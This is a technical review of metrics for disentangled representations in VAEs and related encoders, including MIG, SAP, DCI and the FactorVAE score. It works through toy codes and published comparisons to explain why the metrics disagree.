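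With K factors, chance accuracy is 1/K, so Carbonneau and colleagues suggest rescaling the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores to put chance near 0. They call the first score Z-diff and the second Z-min Variance. They also describe a reversed version, Z-max Variance, which fixes every factor except one and finds the dimension that varies most.

The interventional robustness score, or IRS, which Suter and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the classifier with distances. Suppose that dimension zᵢ is meant to encode factor vⱼ. We fix vⱼ and record the average of zᵢ. Then we also set the other factors, choosing the values that push zᵢ furthest from that average. The score compares this shift with the largest shift possible when no factor is fixed beforehand:

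IRS(zᵢ, vⱼ) = 1 − (largest shift with vⱼ fixed, averaged over the values of vⱼ) / (largest shift with nothing fixed).

To score a whole code, IRS assigns each dimension to the factor that gives it the highest score, then averages these scores, giving more weight to dimensions that can move further. Codes A and B score 1 because no other factor disturbs any of their dimensions. The merged dimension of code C runs from 0 to 15 with an average of 7.5, so its largest shift from the average is 7.5. Fixing v1 reduces the largest shift to 1.5, for a score of 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.8. Fixing v2 reduces it only to 6, for a score of 0.2, so code C gets 0.8. The score is high even though v2 can be recovered exactly from the merged dimension, because IRS measures the size of movements and v2 moves the dimension only a little.

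### The gap between the two best dimensions

Kumar and colleagues introduced the SAP score, short for separated attribute predictability, together with DIP-VAE. DCI predicts each factor from the whole code, whereas SAP uses one dimension at a time. For every pair of a dimension and a factor, a linear regression predicts the factor from that dimension alone. The entry in the relation matrix is the regression's R², the share of the factor's variance that it explains. The score is the difference between the best and second-best dimension for each factor, averaged over the K factors:

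SAP = (1/K) Σⱼ (S₁ⱼ − S₂ⱼ),

where S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are the highest and second-highest R² for factor vⱼ. The gap is small if two dimensions predict the factor about equally well, or if no dimension predicts it well.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG, together with the β-TCVAE. It has almost the same form:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ (I₁ⱼ − I₂ⱼ) / H(vⱼ).

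I₁ⱼ and I₂ⱼ are the two highest values of mutual information between any dimension and factor vⱼ. H(vⱼ) is the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify its value. Each toy factor has an entropy of 2 bits. Dividing by H(vⱼ) keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues considered averaging only the highest values, but subtracted the second-highest for two reasons. First, the subtraction penalizes rotation. If we rotate size and brightness by 45 degrees, both dimensions contain the same amount of information about size, and the gap falls to zero. Second, it favors compact codes. They consider it unnecessary for a second dimension to carry information about a factor that one dimension already represents reliably.

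*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes MIG in two steps, filling in a "matrix of informativeness" and then subtracting the top two entries for each factor. Seen this way, SAP and MIG use essentially the same aggregation and differ in the estimator. Yet they rank codes B and C in opposite orders:

| Score and code | Gap for v1 | Gap for v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, code B | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.8 |
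| SAP, code C | 16/17 − 0 ≈ 0.94 | 1/17 − 0 ≈ 0.06 | 0.5 |
| MIG, code B | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 | (2 − 0)/2 = 1 | 0.5 |
| MIG, code C | (2 − 0)/2 = 1 | (2 − 0)/2 = 1 | 1 |

In code B, a and b each give 1 bit of information about v1, so the MIG gap between them is zero. But v1 = 2a + b, so a contributes 1 to its variance of 1.25 and b contributes 0.25. A linear fit therefore explains 80 per cent of the variance with a and 20 per cent with b, a gap of 60 percentage points. In code C, the merged dimension gives 2 bits about v2, but a linear fit on that dimension explains only 1/17 of v2's variance.

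The comparison reverses again if we treat the factors as categories. SAP then replaces R² with the accuracy of a classifier, such as a decision tree, and sets the entries for dead dimensions to 0. A tree trained on only a or only b predicts v1 correctly half the time, so code B has no gap for v1. For v2, the gap is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because a tree trained on an unrelated live dimension is still right a quarter of the time. The average is about 0.38. For code C, a deep enough tree recovers both factors from the merged dimension, and the dead dimension counts as 0, so the score is 1. Code A, the exact copy, scores only 0.75, because its second-best dimension is live and scores at chance.

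### Scoring each dimension instead

SAP and MIG look at one factor at a time, so they do not check whether two factors have the same best dimension. Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score looks at one dimension at a time. If v* is the factor that shares the most information with dimension zᵢ, the score for that dimension is

1 − Σ I(zᵢ; vⱼ)² / [(K − 1) · I(zᵢ; v*)²],

where the sum runs over all factors except v*. The score is 1 if the dimension carries information about only one factor and 0 if it carries equal amounts about all of them. The overall score is the average over dimensions.

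Each dimension of code B carries information about only one factor, so code B scores 1. The merged dimension of code C scores 1 − 2²/(1 × 2²) = 0. For the constant dimension, the formula gives 0/0. If we leave that dimension out, code C scores 0. If we count it as perfectly modular because it carries information about at most one factor, code C scores 0.5.

| Score | Code A, copy | Code B, "split" | Code C, "merged" |
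|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score (chance is 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IRS | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| SAP, regression | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| SAP, classification | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Modularity score | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Carbonneau and colleagues describe three scores that try to make up for MIG's failure to detect when factors share a dimension. MIG-sup, which is meant to be used alongside MIG, calculates the gap for each dimension instead of each factor. It gives code B 0.67 and code C 0. DCIMIG also starts with a gap for each dimension, but then keeps the largest gap for each factor, adds these gaps and divides the sum by the total entropy of the factors. It gives code B 3/4 and code C 0.

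JEMMIG subtracts MIG's gap from the joint entropy of each factor and its best dimension, which grows if that dimension encodes anything besides the factor. Lower is better, and codes A, B and C get 0, 1 and 2 bits before rescaling. All three scores rate code B above code C, whereas MIG rates code C higher.

### How the estimator changes the verdict

The aggregation determines which property a score measures, but only if the estimator detects the relations between factors and dimensions. A gap for each factor then rewards compactness, and a comparison within each dimension rewards modularity. We can check this by combining both estimators with both aggregations, as Locatello and colleagues did for trained models.

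| Estimator | Aggregation | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | gap for each factor (MIG) | 0.5 | 1 |
| R² of a linear fit | gap for each factor (SAP) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | Modularity formula | 1 | 0 |
| R² of a linear fit | Modularity formula | 1 | 0.996 |

In the last row, a formula designed to detect shared dimensions gives a nearly perfect score to a code that keeps everything in one dimension. The R² values for that dimension are 16/17 and 1/17, a ratio of 16 to 1. The formula squares these values, which raises the ratio to 256 to 1 and gives a score of 1 − 1/256.

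Mutual information avoids this problem in theory, but the usual estimate depends on the number of bins for the code values. This number matters a great deal for code C, whose merged dimension takes 16 values:

- With 20 equal bins, every value falls into its own bin. The estimates are 2 bits for each factor, and the Modularity score is 0.
- With 8 bins, neighbouring values share a bin. The estimates are 2 bits for v1 and 1 bit for v2, and the Modularity score is 0.75.
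- With 4 bins, each bin contains exactly the codes with one value of v1. The estimate for v2 falls to 0, and the Modularity score is 1.

Twenty bins are enough here only because the toy factors have few values. In dSprites, the horizontal position x and the vertical position y take 32 values each. Suppose an encoder merges them into one dimension, 32x + y, which has 1,024 values and determines both positions exactly. With 20 bins, this dimension appears to carry about 3.9 bits about x and only 0.07 about y, so its Modularity score is above 0.99.

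### The settings inside a score

Locatello and colleagues list the settings they used, including the bins, the batch size, the type of classifier, the number of images and the rule for discarding dead dimensions. Many later researchers adopted their code.

| Score | Data | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 10,000 training and 5,000 test examples, each from two batches of 64 images | logistic regression with default settings |
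| FactorVAE score | 10,000 training and 5,000 test examples, each from one batch of 64 images | drops dimensions with variance below 0.05, estimated from 10,000 images |
| SAP | 10,000 training and 5,000 test images | linear support vector machine with C = 0.01 |
| MIG and Modularity score | 10,000 images | 20 bins for each dimension |

Computing the BetaVAE score for one model requires encoding 15,000 × 128 = 1.92 million images, more than twice as many as dSprites contains. The FactorVAE score requires about half as many, and MIG requires only 10,000.

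Kim and Mnih divide each dimension by its standard deviation so that rescaling a dimension doesn't change the score. The cut-off at a variance of 0.05 can undo this property because it applies before the division. If we divide code A by ten, each dimension has a variance of 0.0125, and the cut-off discards both, although the code has lost no information. This is unlikely to matter for VAEs whose live dimensions have a variance near 1, but it could matter for other encoders.

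Locatello and colleagues computed SAP with a support vector machine, a classifier whose parameter C controls how closely it fits the training data. They therefore used the classification form of SAP, even for factors with a natural order, such as position. That choice alone reverses the ranking on the toy codes.

Locatello and colleagues also changed MIG. They computed it from a sample of the images and used only the mean of the distribution that the encoder outputs for each image, to be consistent with the other scores. Chen and colleagues, who introduced MIG, used every image in the data set and the whole distribution. They also counted only four factors of dSprites and treated shape as noise.

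Later papers vary the settings again. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) computes MIG with 20 bins on dSprites and 50 on the Beamsynthesis data set. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) changes the formula, dividing the gap by the total mutual information instead of the factor's entropy. This makes no difference for the toy codes, but it can change the score a lot for codes that lose information. If one dimension carries 0.5 of a factor's 2 bits and the other dimensions carry none, the original MIG for that factor is 0.5/2 = 0.25, while the variant gives 0.5/0.5 = 1.

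Descriptions of the same score also vary between papers. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) describes DCI-D as using linear classifiers to predict factors from individual dimensions, which is closer to SAP. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing how each score was implemented as well as its name.

### Why new scores keep arriving

The papers that introduced the BetaVAE score, SAP, the FactorVAE score and MIG also introduced new training methods. Carbonneau and colleagues say researchers usually propose a new score with a method to show benefits that existing scores miss.

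Each team objected to the earlier scores. Kumar and colleagues wanted a score that agreed better with what people see in the decoded pictures. Kim and Mnih argued that the BetaVAE score depends on how the linear classifier is trained and can be perfect even when the code omits a factor. Chen and colleagues found both the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores too dependent on settings and not general enough. Their own score, MIG, can handle any distribution of codes for which mutual information can be estimated.

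Fixing these faults did not bring the scores closer together. In 2018, two teams independently arrived at the same training penalty, one for FactorVAE and the other for β-TCVAE. They wanted nearly the same thing from a model, but the merged code scores at chance level on one team's metric and perfectly on the other's.

This practice also lets researchers choose the standard by which others judge their method. One safeguard is to check whether the method also does best on older scores. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* introduces an autoencoder that restricts each code dimension to a few learned values. On Shapes3D, it gets 0.95 on the paper's own modularity score, against 0.72 for the best competing autoencoder, and it also leads on the older DCI-D, 0.81 to 0.61.

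New scores have continued to appear, with and without new methods:

- **2019, scores that need no factor labels.** Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, wanted scores that work on real data and require no training. One of their measures is the information about the image that a code would lose without a given dimension, I(x; z) − I(x; z without zᵢ). If a code stores a factor twice, deleting either copy loses nothing, so both copies get 0.
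- **2023, InfoMEC.** This is the set of three scores in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. It replaces bins with an estimator based on nearest neighbours when the code is continuous, and it replaces gaps with ratios. If a factor shares 1, 0.5 and 0 bits with three dimensions, the gap between the top two is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the third value rises from 0 to 0.5. The ratio of the largest value to the total falls from 0.67 to 0.5. InfoM applies the ratio to each dimension to measure modularity, and InfoC applies it to each factor to measure compactness. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. InfoE measures explicitness, which for continuous factors is the R² of a linear regression on the whole code. Code B gets 1 for InfoM, 1 for InfoE and 0.63 for InfoC. Code C gets 0 for InfoM and 0.5 for InfoE, while InfoC is undefined because only one live dimension remains.
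- **2024, EDI.** *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* bases this score on how exclusively factors and dimensions belong to each other. Its stated advantages are fewer ad hoc decisions and more stable results.
- **2025, T-MEX.** Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, designed this score for factors that influence one another, where R² and MCC can be misleading. The user first states which factors each part of the code should measure. For every part and factor, a statistical test then checks whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. The score is the number of results that contradict the user's table, so lower is better. If the user expects code C's merged dimension to measure only v1, the test should also detect v2, which adds 1 to the score. Even a perfect code can score above 0 by chance.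 With two pairs that should be unrelated and a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the expected score is up to 0.1.
- **2025, the Linear Disentanglement Score.** Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, introduced it with a model called Aux-VAE. For each factor, it divides the largest correlation with any dimension by the sum of the absolute correlations with all dimensions, then averages over factors. It requires no extra predictor.
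- **2026, LSSI.** *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) relates code dimensions to the input features instead of the factors. The score is 1 if each informative dimension has its own separate set of features. This probably suits tables of measurements better than images, where several factors affect the same pixels.

The Linear Disentanglement Score measures compactness, so it gives a higher score to the merged code (C) than to the split one (B). Each factor in code C correlates with only one live dimension, so both ratios are 1 and the code gets a perfect score, while code B gets 0.83. SAP in its regression form gives code C 0.5. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a high SAP score doesn't rule out one dimension encoding several factors, and they present their own score as a more thorough assessment, but on code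 C their score is the one that misses this problem.

Aux-VAE's results need similar care. On simulated images of galaxies, with all five factors supplied in training, it got 0.88 on the new score and 0.81 on the older SAP, compared with 0.48 and 0.39 for a β-VAE that was not given the factors. But Aux-VAE's training objective directly rewards correlation between each supplied factor and that factor's own dimension, and penalises correlation with the others. Both scores measure something very close to this.

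Some papers use newer scores, such as InfoMEC in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), but these scores have not replaced the older ones. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) noted that there was still no standard metric and evaluated its method with MIG, DCI-D and SAP.

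## How far do the scores agree on trained models, and where does the disagreement come from?

Codes B and C are extreme cases, and an encoder trained on images may never produce anything like them. If every trained code were close to either a copy of the factors or a thorough mixture of them, the scores would rank the codes in much the same order, even if they were meant to measure different properties. How much the scores agree therefore depends on which codes training produces as well as on the formulas.

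### The design of the large comparison

Locatello and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorem, also compared the scores on trained models. The 2019 version of their study used six training methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They gave each method six regularisation strengths, which are values of the setting that controls its penalty. For the β-VAE these were β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16. They trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. This gave 6 × 6 × 50 = 1,800 models for each of the seven data sets, or 12,600 in total. They scored every model with the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP, DCI-D and the Modularity score.

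In the 2020 journal version, Locatello and colleagues added the MPI3D data set and the score IRS, bringing the totals to 14,400 models, eight data sets and seven scores. Repeating the whole study would take about 2.9 years on one graphics processor of the kind they used.

Three of the data sets are harder variants of dSprites. Color-dSprites gives each shape a random colour, Noisy-dSprites fills the background with random noise, and Scream-dSprites places the shape on a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. In these variants the factors no longer determine the whole image. The other data sets are dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D.

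Locatello and colleagues gave all models the same network architecture, ten code dimensions and 300,000 training steps, and fixed the list of settings before they saw any results. The comparison between methods is therefore fair, but it covers only VAEs with short codes, trained on images with a few independent factors.

They compared pairs of scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the models from best to worst by each score and correlates the positions. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

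Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, which can differ greatly. In a thesis, Tonnaer trained ten β-VAEs on Square, a data set with two circular factors. The models averaged 0.98 on the BetaVAE score, which is almost perfect, but only 0.02 on each of DCI-D, MIG and SAP. Two scores with such different levels could still rank a set of models identically, and the large comparison tests only the ranking.

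### Strong agreement on three data sets, mild on five

Locatello and colleagues found that the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and DCI-D correlated strongly with one another on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, and mildly on the other five data sets. The Modularity score did not fit this pattern, and IRS fit it only partly.

Within the group, agreement was especially close between the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, and between MIG and DCI-D. The first is unsurprising, because both scores hold a factor fixed and train a classifier to identify it. The second is harder to explain, because MIG measures whether a factor is spread over several dimensions, while DCI-D measures whether a dimension mixes several factors.

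The study found strong agreement between the scores on some data sets and mild agreement on others, so it is wrong to summarise it as finding weak correlation between all the scores. Carbonneau and colleagues come closer when they write that most scores correlate on simple data sets but not on more complex and realistic ones. This still overstates the disagreement, because the scores agreed at least mildly on both groups of data sets. The division into simple and realistic data also doesn't match the results well. Scream-dSprites, which has cluttered painted backgrounds, showed strong agreement, while Shapes3D, which consists of clean computer drawings, showed mild agreement.

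IRS tests whether a dimension stays the same when other factors change, while the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test which dimension stays the same when one factor is fixed. Locatello and colleagues link these two tests to restrictiveness and consistency, properties that Shu and colleagues defined and that are equivalent when the factors are independent. Yet IRS did not correlate strongly with the other two scores. Because it also agreed poorly with the remaining scores, Locatello and colleagues suspect a problem with how it is computed. The equivalence also applies only to codes that have one of the properties for every factor, and hardly any trained model produces such a code.

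### Two models that look alike

A FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I (the version of DIP-VAE that works on the encoder's means), both trained on Shapes3D, show what can happen even within the closest pairs. Locatello and colleagues varied one code dimension at a time and judged from the resulting pictures that the two models were about equally disentangled. If anything, they preferred the DIP-VAE-I, because one dimension of the FactorVAE also changed the object's shape slightly.

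| Model | MIG | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE scores twice as high on MIG, but the DIP-VAE-I scores clearly higher on DCI-D. Locatello and colleagues say that one can find similar examples for other scores by searching for models on which two scores differ widely. The pair was therefore chosen as an extreme case and doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

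The DIP-VAE-I penalty is a likely explanation. It pushes the variance of every code dimension towards 1, which discourages dead dimensions, but Shapes3D has only six factors for ten dimensions. The four spare dimensions have to vary with something, and each might encode a second function of a factor that already has a dimension, such as the sine of an angle whose cosine is already encoded. If four of the six factors had two equally informative dimensions and the other two had one each, a code that lost no information would have a MIG of 2/6, or 0.33, and a DCI-D of 1. These values are close to the reported scores, although other arrangements could produce those scores too.

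### Choosing a model with one score and judging it with another

Researchers usually need a score to pick a model. Locatello and colleagues simulated this choice. They drew a seed, a score and a data set at random, and found which setting scored highest among the 36 models trained with that seed (six methods at six strengths). Then they compared that setting, under another seed, with a model picked at random. Over 10,000 trials, they counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model. Guessing would succeed about half the time.

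| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

If seeds made no difference, the first figure would be 100 per cent, since the chosen setting would always match or beat every other. Randomness in training alone therefore makes the choice fail about one time in five. Judging by a different score lowers the success rate to 62.1 per cent, almost as much as changing the data set does. When both change, choosing a setting by its score is barely better than choosing at random.

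The 62.1 per cent figure probably understates how interchangeable most of the scores are. Of the 42 ways to choose by one score and judge by another, 22 involve IRS or the Modularity score, the two that agreed least with the rest. Switching between two of the other scores, such as BetaVAE and FactorVAE, should make less difference.

Locatello and colleagues also compared the disentanglement scores with measures that need no factor labels: reconstruction error, the training objective and two other quantities available during training. They found some correlations, but no pattern clear enough to use for choosing models.

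Two scores can have a high rank correlation and still select different models. Suppose one score ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's correlation is 0.8, which most people would call strong, but A is the top model under the first score and B is the top model under the second. Kendall's correlation is based on how the scores order each pair of models. They agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, so it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

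Carbonneau and colleagues ran a small test of model selection. They trained β-VAEs on Cars3D and SmallNORB with six values of β, from 0.001 to 100, and six code lengths, from 2 to 64 dimensions. For each data set, they ranked the 36 resulting codes by each score, as someone tuning a model would, and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. Different scores led to different choices, even when designed to measure the same property. Correlations were often weak and sometimes negative. Most pairs of scores correlated in the same direction on both data sets, especially when the correlation was strong, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement.

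This sounds worse than the result of the large comparison, but the two are consistent. Cars3D and SmallNORB are among the data sets on which Locatello and colleagues found only mild agreement. Carbonneau and colleagues also varied the length of the code, which Locatello and colleagues held at ten. Cars3D has three factors, so a code with two dimensions can't give each factor its own dimension, while a code with 64 has room for many copies of each. Scores for modularity and compactness should disagree under these conditions. The test also had only one model per setting, 36 in all, so a few lucky or unlucky seeds can change the ranking considerably.

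### Swapping estimators and aggregations

When two of MIG, SAP, DCI-D and the Modularity score disagree, the disagreement could come from their estimators or from how they aggregate the estimates. Locatello and colleagues separated these two causes by pairing every estimator with every aggregation method.

They used three estimators:

- the importance that gradient boosted trees give each dimension (normally used for DCI-D),
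- mutual information (normally used for MIG and the Modularity score),
- the accuracy of a support vector machine that sees one dimension at a time (normally used for SAP).

They put each matrix through the aggregations of MIG, SAP, DCI-D, DCI-C and the Modularity score.

When given the same matrix, the aggregation steps of MIG, SAP and DCI-C always produced strongly correlated scores. The aggregation step of DCI-D consistently correlated less strongly with those of MIG and SAP. Their formulas suggest this split, since MIG, SAP and DCI-C measure compactness while DCI-D measures modularity.

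This reverses the result for the original scores, where MIG was closer to DCI-D than to SAP. MIG and SAP have nearly the same aggregation, so the gap between them must come mainly from their estimators. The support vector machine produces a matrix with a long tail, in which many dimensions seem moderately related to many factors. Locatello and colleagues suspect that these entries are partly spurious, because the method fits a separate threshold for each dimension and factor and sometimes does so poorly.

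They then kept the aggregation fixed and changed the matrix. The ranking of the models generally changed, by an amount that depended on the data set. The aggregations of MIG and SAP were less sensitive to the change than those of DCI-D and the Modularity score.

A small calculation suggests why a long tail affects DCI-D so much. If a matrix of five factors and five dimensions has entries of 1 where a dimension matches its factor and 0 elsewhere, DCI-D is 1, and so is the gap between the two highest entries for each factor. If a different estimator raises every 0 to 0.2, the gap falls to 0.8, but DCI-D falls to 0.19. This is because each row, divided by its total, becomes (0.56, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11), which is not far from an even spread. If the height of the tail varies from model to model, it can therefore change how the models rank under DCI-D while hardly affecting a score based on gaps.

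The estimators also differed on which factors a given code entangles. To identify the entangled factors, Locatello and colleagues drew each matrix as a network, with a line between each factor and each dimension as strong as the matrix entry. They removed the weaker lines step by step and recorded which factors remained connected through a shared dimension. For the Shapes3D model with the best DCI-D, the more entangled pair was object colour and size according to the boosted trees, but camera angle and wall colour according to mutual information. On dSprites and Color-dSprites, some of the same factors were hard to separate under all the estimators, but on the other data sets the results differed significantly.

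### Why different definitions can still give similar rankings

Scores for compactness and modularity can agree strongly, even though the two properties are different, because trained VAEs seldom have one without the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that their models tended towards either one-to-one codes, like code A, or many-to-many codes, in which factors spread over several dimensions and dimensions mix several factors. Both kinds of score are high for one-to-one codes and low for many-to-many codes. The scores conflict on one-to-many codes, which were less common.

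The agreement on dSprites is thus partly a fact about VAEs trained on dSprites. A different training method, or a longer code, could produce more of the one-sided codes and reduce the agreement without any change in the scores. Locatello and colleagues say that the scores measure different notions that are "generally correlated in practice but not equivalent". (Their concluding list states that the scores "do measure the same notion", but this contradicts their results and looks like a misprint for "do not".)

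This doesn't explain the Modularity score's results. Modularity measures the same property as DCI-D, so the two should agree, but Modularity's correlation with the other scores varied widely from one matrix to another and was sometimes negative. Carbonneau and colleagues criticize the large study for never interpreting this result.

One probable cause is the treatment of dimensions that carry no information. DCI-D gives them almost no weight, and MIG looks only at the two best dimensions for each factor. The Modularity score is a plain average over all dimensions. For a dimension unrelated to any factor, the true mutual information is zero, but an estimate from a finite sample comes out slightly above zero. The expected excess is roughly proportional to the number of values the factor can take, minus one. The factors of dSprites have 3, 6, 32, 32 and 40 values. An uninformative dimension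 therefore seems to be most closely related to rotation, which has 40, and it scores about

1 − (2² + 5² + 31² + 31²) / (4 × 39²) ≈ 0.68.

A code with five perfect dimensions and five uninformative ones would then average 0.84. A code whose ten dimensions each encode a single factor, with two dimensions per factor, would score close to 1. The Modularity score therefore depends on how many dimensions a model leaves unused, even when the useful dimensions are equally modular. That number can vary with the training method and the strength of its penalty.

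### The encoder's means and its samples

Scores can also disagree because they are computed on different codes from the same model. One code is the encoder's means, and the other is the random samples that training draws around them. Locatello and colleagues computed their scores on the means, but they also compared the two codes. They took 10,000 images for each model, fitted a normal distribution to the codes and computed its total correlation, which is zero when the dimensions are uncorrelated. For the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of the samples, as intended, but substantially increased that of the means. For FactorVAE, the total correlation of the means also increased, but by less. Only DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises the covariances of the means, kept the means consistently close to uncorrelated.

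Random noise in the encoder can hide a correlation between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions have identical means that vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each. The means have a correlation of 1, but the samples have a correlation of only 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. The training penalty is computed on the samples, so it does almost nothing to remove the correlation, while a score computed on the means is based on two identical dimensions. Two papers that report MIG for the same model may therefore be scoring different codes if one uses the means and the other uses the samples.

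### How many labelled examples a score needs

Each score is estimated from a sample of images, and noise in the estimates limits how well two scores can agree. Suppose two scores would have a correlation of r with unlimited data, and each is recomputed on a new sample. If their correlations with their own repeats are r₁ and r₂, we can expect to observe a correlation of about r × √(r₁r₂) between the two scores. Two scores that measure exactly the same thing would therefore have an observed correlation of only about 0.7 if each had a correlation of 0.7 with its own repeats.

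Locatello and colleagues tested whether sampling noise causes the disagreement by computing each score twice. With 10,000 examples, the two runs ranked the models in much the same order, so sampling noise is not a major cause in their study. With only 100 examples, the rankings were much less stable. The FactorVAE score and IRS were the most stable at that size, followed by DCI-D and MIG. Someone with few labelled images can therefore expect less agreement between scores than the study found.

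### How much depends on the random seed

The same model settings can give very different codes from one training run to the next. Locatello and colleagues measured how much of the variance in each score a model's settings explained. The training method alone explained 37 per cent on average, and the method together with its regularisation strength explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, and a run with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings because it had a better seed.

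Those averages match the six scores and seven data sets of the 2019 version. The full table in the journal version, which includes IRS and MPI3D, gives averages of 43 and 64 per cent. It also shows large differences between the scores. These are the averages over the eight data sets:

| Score | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 71% | 90% | 10% |
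| DCI-D | 43% | 74% | 26% |
| MIG | 35% | 63% | 37% |
| BetaVAE score | 41% | 62% | 38% |
| FactorVAE score | 43% | 60% | 40% |
| Modularity score | 41% | 54% | 46% |
| SAP | 28% | 47% | 53% |

The researcher's training choices explain less than half of the variation in SAP. If a paper compares two methods by SAP with only a few runs of each, a difference in their scores could easily come from the random seeds rather than the methods.

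The differences also limit how far some scores can agree. On Cars3D, method and strength explain 97 per cent of the variance in IRS but only 5 per cent of the variance in the BetaVAE score. One score depends almost entirely on the settings and the other almost entirely on the seed. The highest possible linear correlation between them is

√(0.97 × 0.05) + √(0.03 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

The first term is the most that differences between settings can contribute, and the second is the most that differences between seeds can. This limit holds for linear correlation but not exactly for rank correlation. It still shows that IRS and the BetaVAE score respond to different things on that data set. IRS also correlated more strongly than the other scores did with the quantities available during training, which suggests it partly tracks the strength of the penalty.

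### Codes with a thousand dimensions

Many image encoders outside this field produce codes a hundred times as long as those in the large comparison. In *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), Cao, Nai and colleagues tested whether the scores still agree on codes that long. They studied BYOL, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of an image, such as two different crops. BYOL has no decoder, and it needs a long code to train well.

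On SmallNORB, the scores broadly agreed about VAEs with ten dimensions but disagreed about a BYOL model with 1,000. The BYOL model placed high on the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI-D, but low on MIG and SAP.

Cao and colleagues trace this to how the scores depend on the number of dimensions. MIG and SAP measure how far the best dimension for each factor stands out from the second best. Among 1,000 dimensions, the second best is likely to be almost as informative as the best, so these scores are low. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can instead be too high, because their classifiers can use the extra dimensions. On dSprites, a network with 1,000 dimensions and random, untrained weights reached a FactorVAE score of 61.4 per cent, close to many fully trained VAEs. Guessing among five factors would give 20 per cent. An untrained network computes 1,000 arbitrary functions of the image,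 and a few of them will happen to respond mainly to one factor. The FactorVAE score uses only the dimension that varies least, so a few such dimensions can be enough for a high score.

DCI-D also favours long codes, at least with boosted trees. The trees tend to rely on a few dimensions for each factor and ignore the rest, even when the ignored dimensions carry information about several factors. The resulting relation matrix makes the code look more disentangled than it is. DCI-D is also slow to compute, taking more than 14 hours for a 1,000-dimensional BYOL code on Cars3D.

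As a replacement, Cao and colleagues propose MED (mutual information based entropy disentanglement). It fills the relation matrix with mutual information, divides each factor's column by its total, and applies the aggregation of DCI-D. This takes less than 20 seconds for the same code. MED is close to one of the combinations in the swap experiment and differs mainly in dividing by the column totals. On SmallNORB, BYOL gets a MED score of 7.7 out of 100. AnnealedVAE gets 5.5, and all the other VAE methods from the large comparison get 24 to 26.

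Cao and colleagues conclude that three of the older scores overestimate BYOL and two underestimate it. That conclusion depends on treating MED as the reference. They checked MED by eye on six VAEs trained on Shapes3D and found that models with higher MED scores had more dimensions that changed only one property of the image. But they could not do the same for BYOL, which has no decoder to turn its codes back into images.

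The comparison also does not isolate the effect of code length, because BYOL and the VAEs use different training methods. The untrained network is better evidence that length alone can inflate a score, because it has learned nothing from the images. When Cao and colleagues varied code length separately for each method on dSprites, MED rose for BYOL up to about 512 dimensions and fell for the VAEs they tested. Because longer codes affect models differently, correcting a score only for the number of dimensions would not remove the disagreement.

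## Do the scores give the right answer when the answer is known?

Two scores can rank a thousand models in the same order and both be wrong, since they may share a fault. To check a single score, we need a code whose quality we know in advance, and training does not supply one. Researchers therefore skip training and write a formula that turns factor values directly into code values, as with codes A, B and C. Joshi and colleagues, who also use this method, point out that any failure must then come from the score, not the training. Even the simplest of these tests, with independent factors, reveal faults in nearly every common score.

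### A perfect score with a factor missing

The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts which factor the researcher held fixed, using the average differences between paired codes. Kim and Mnih showed that it can reach 100 per cent even when the code leaves out a factor. Suppose three dimensions encode horizontal position, vertical position and size, and nothing encodes rotation. Fixing an encoded factor makes the difference in its dimension zero, while fixing rotation leaves all three differences well above zero. The classifier therefore learns to predict rotation when none of the differences is zero.

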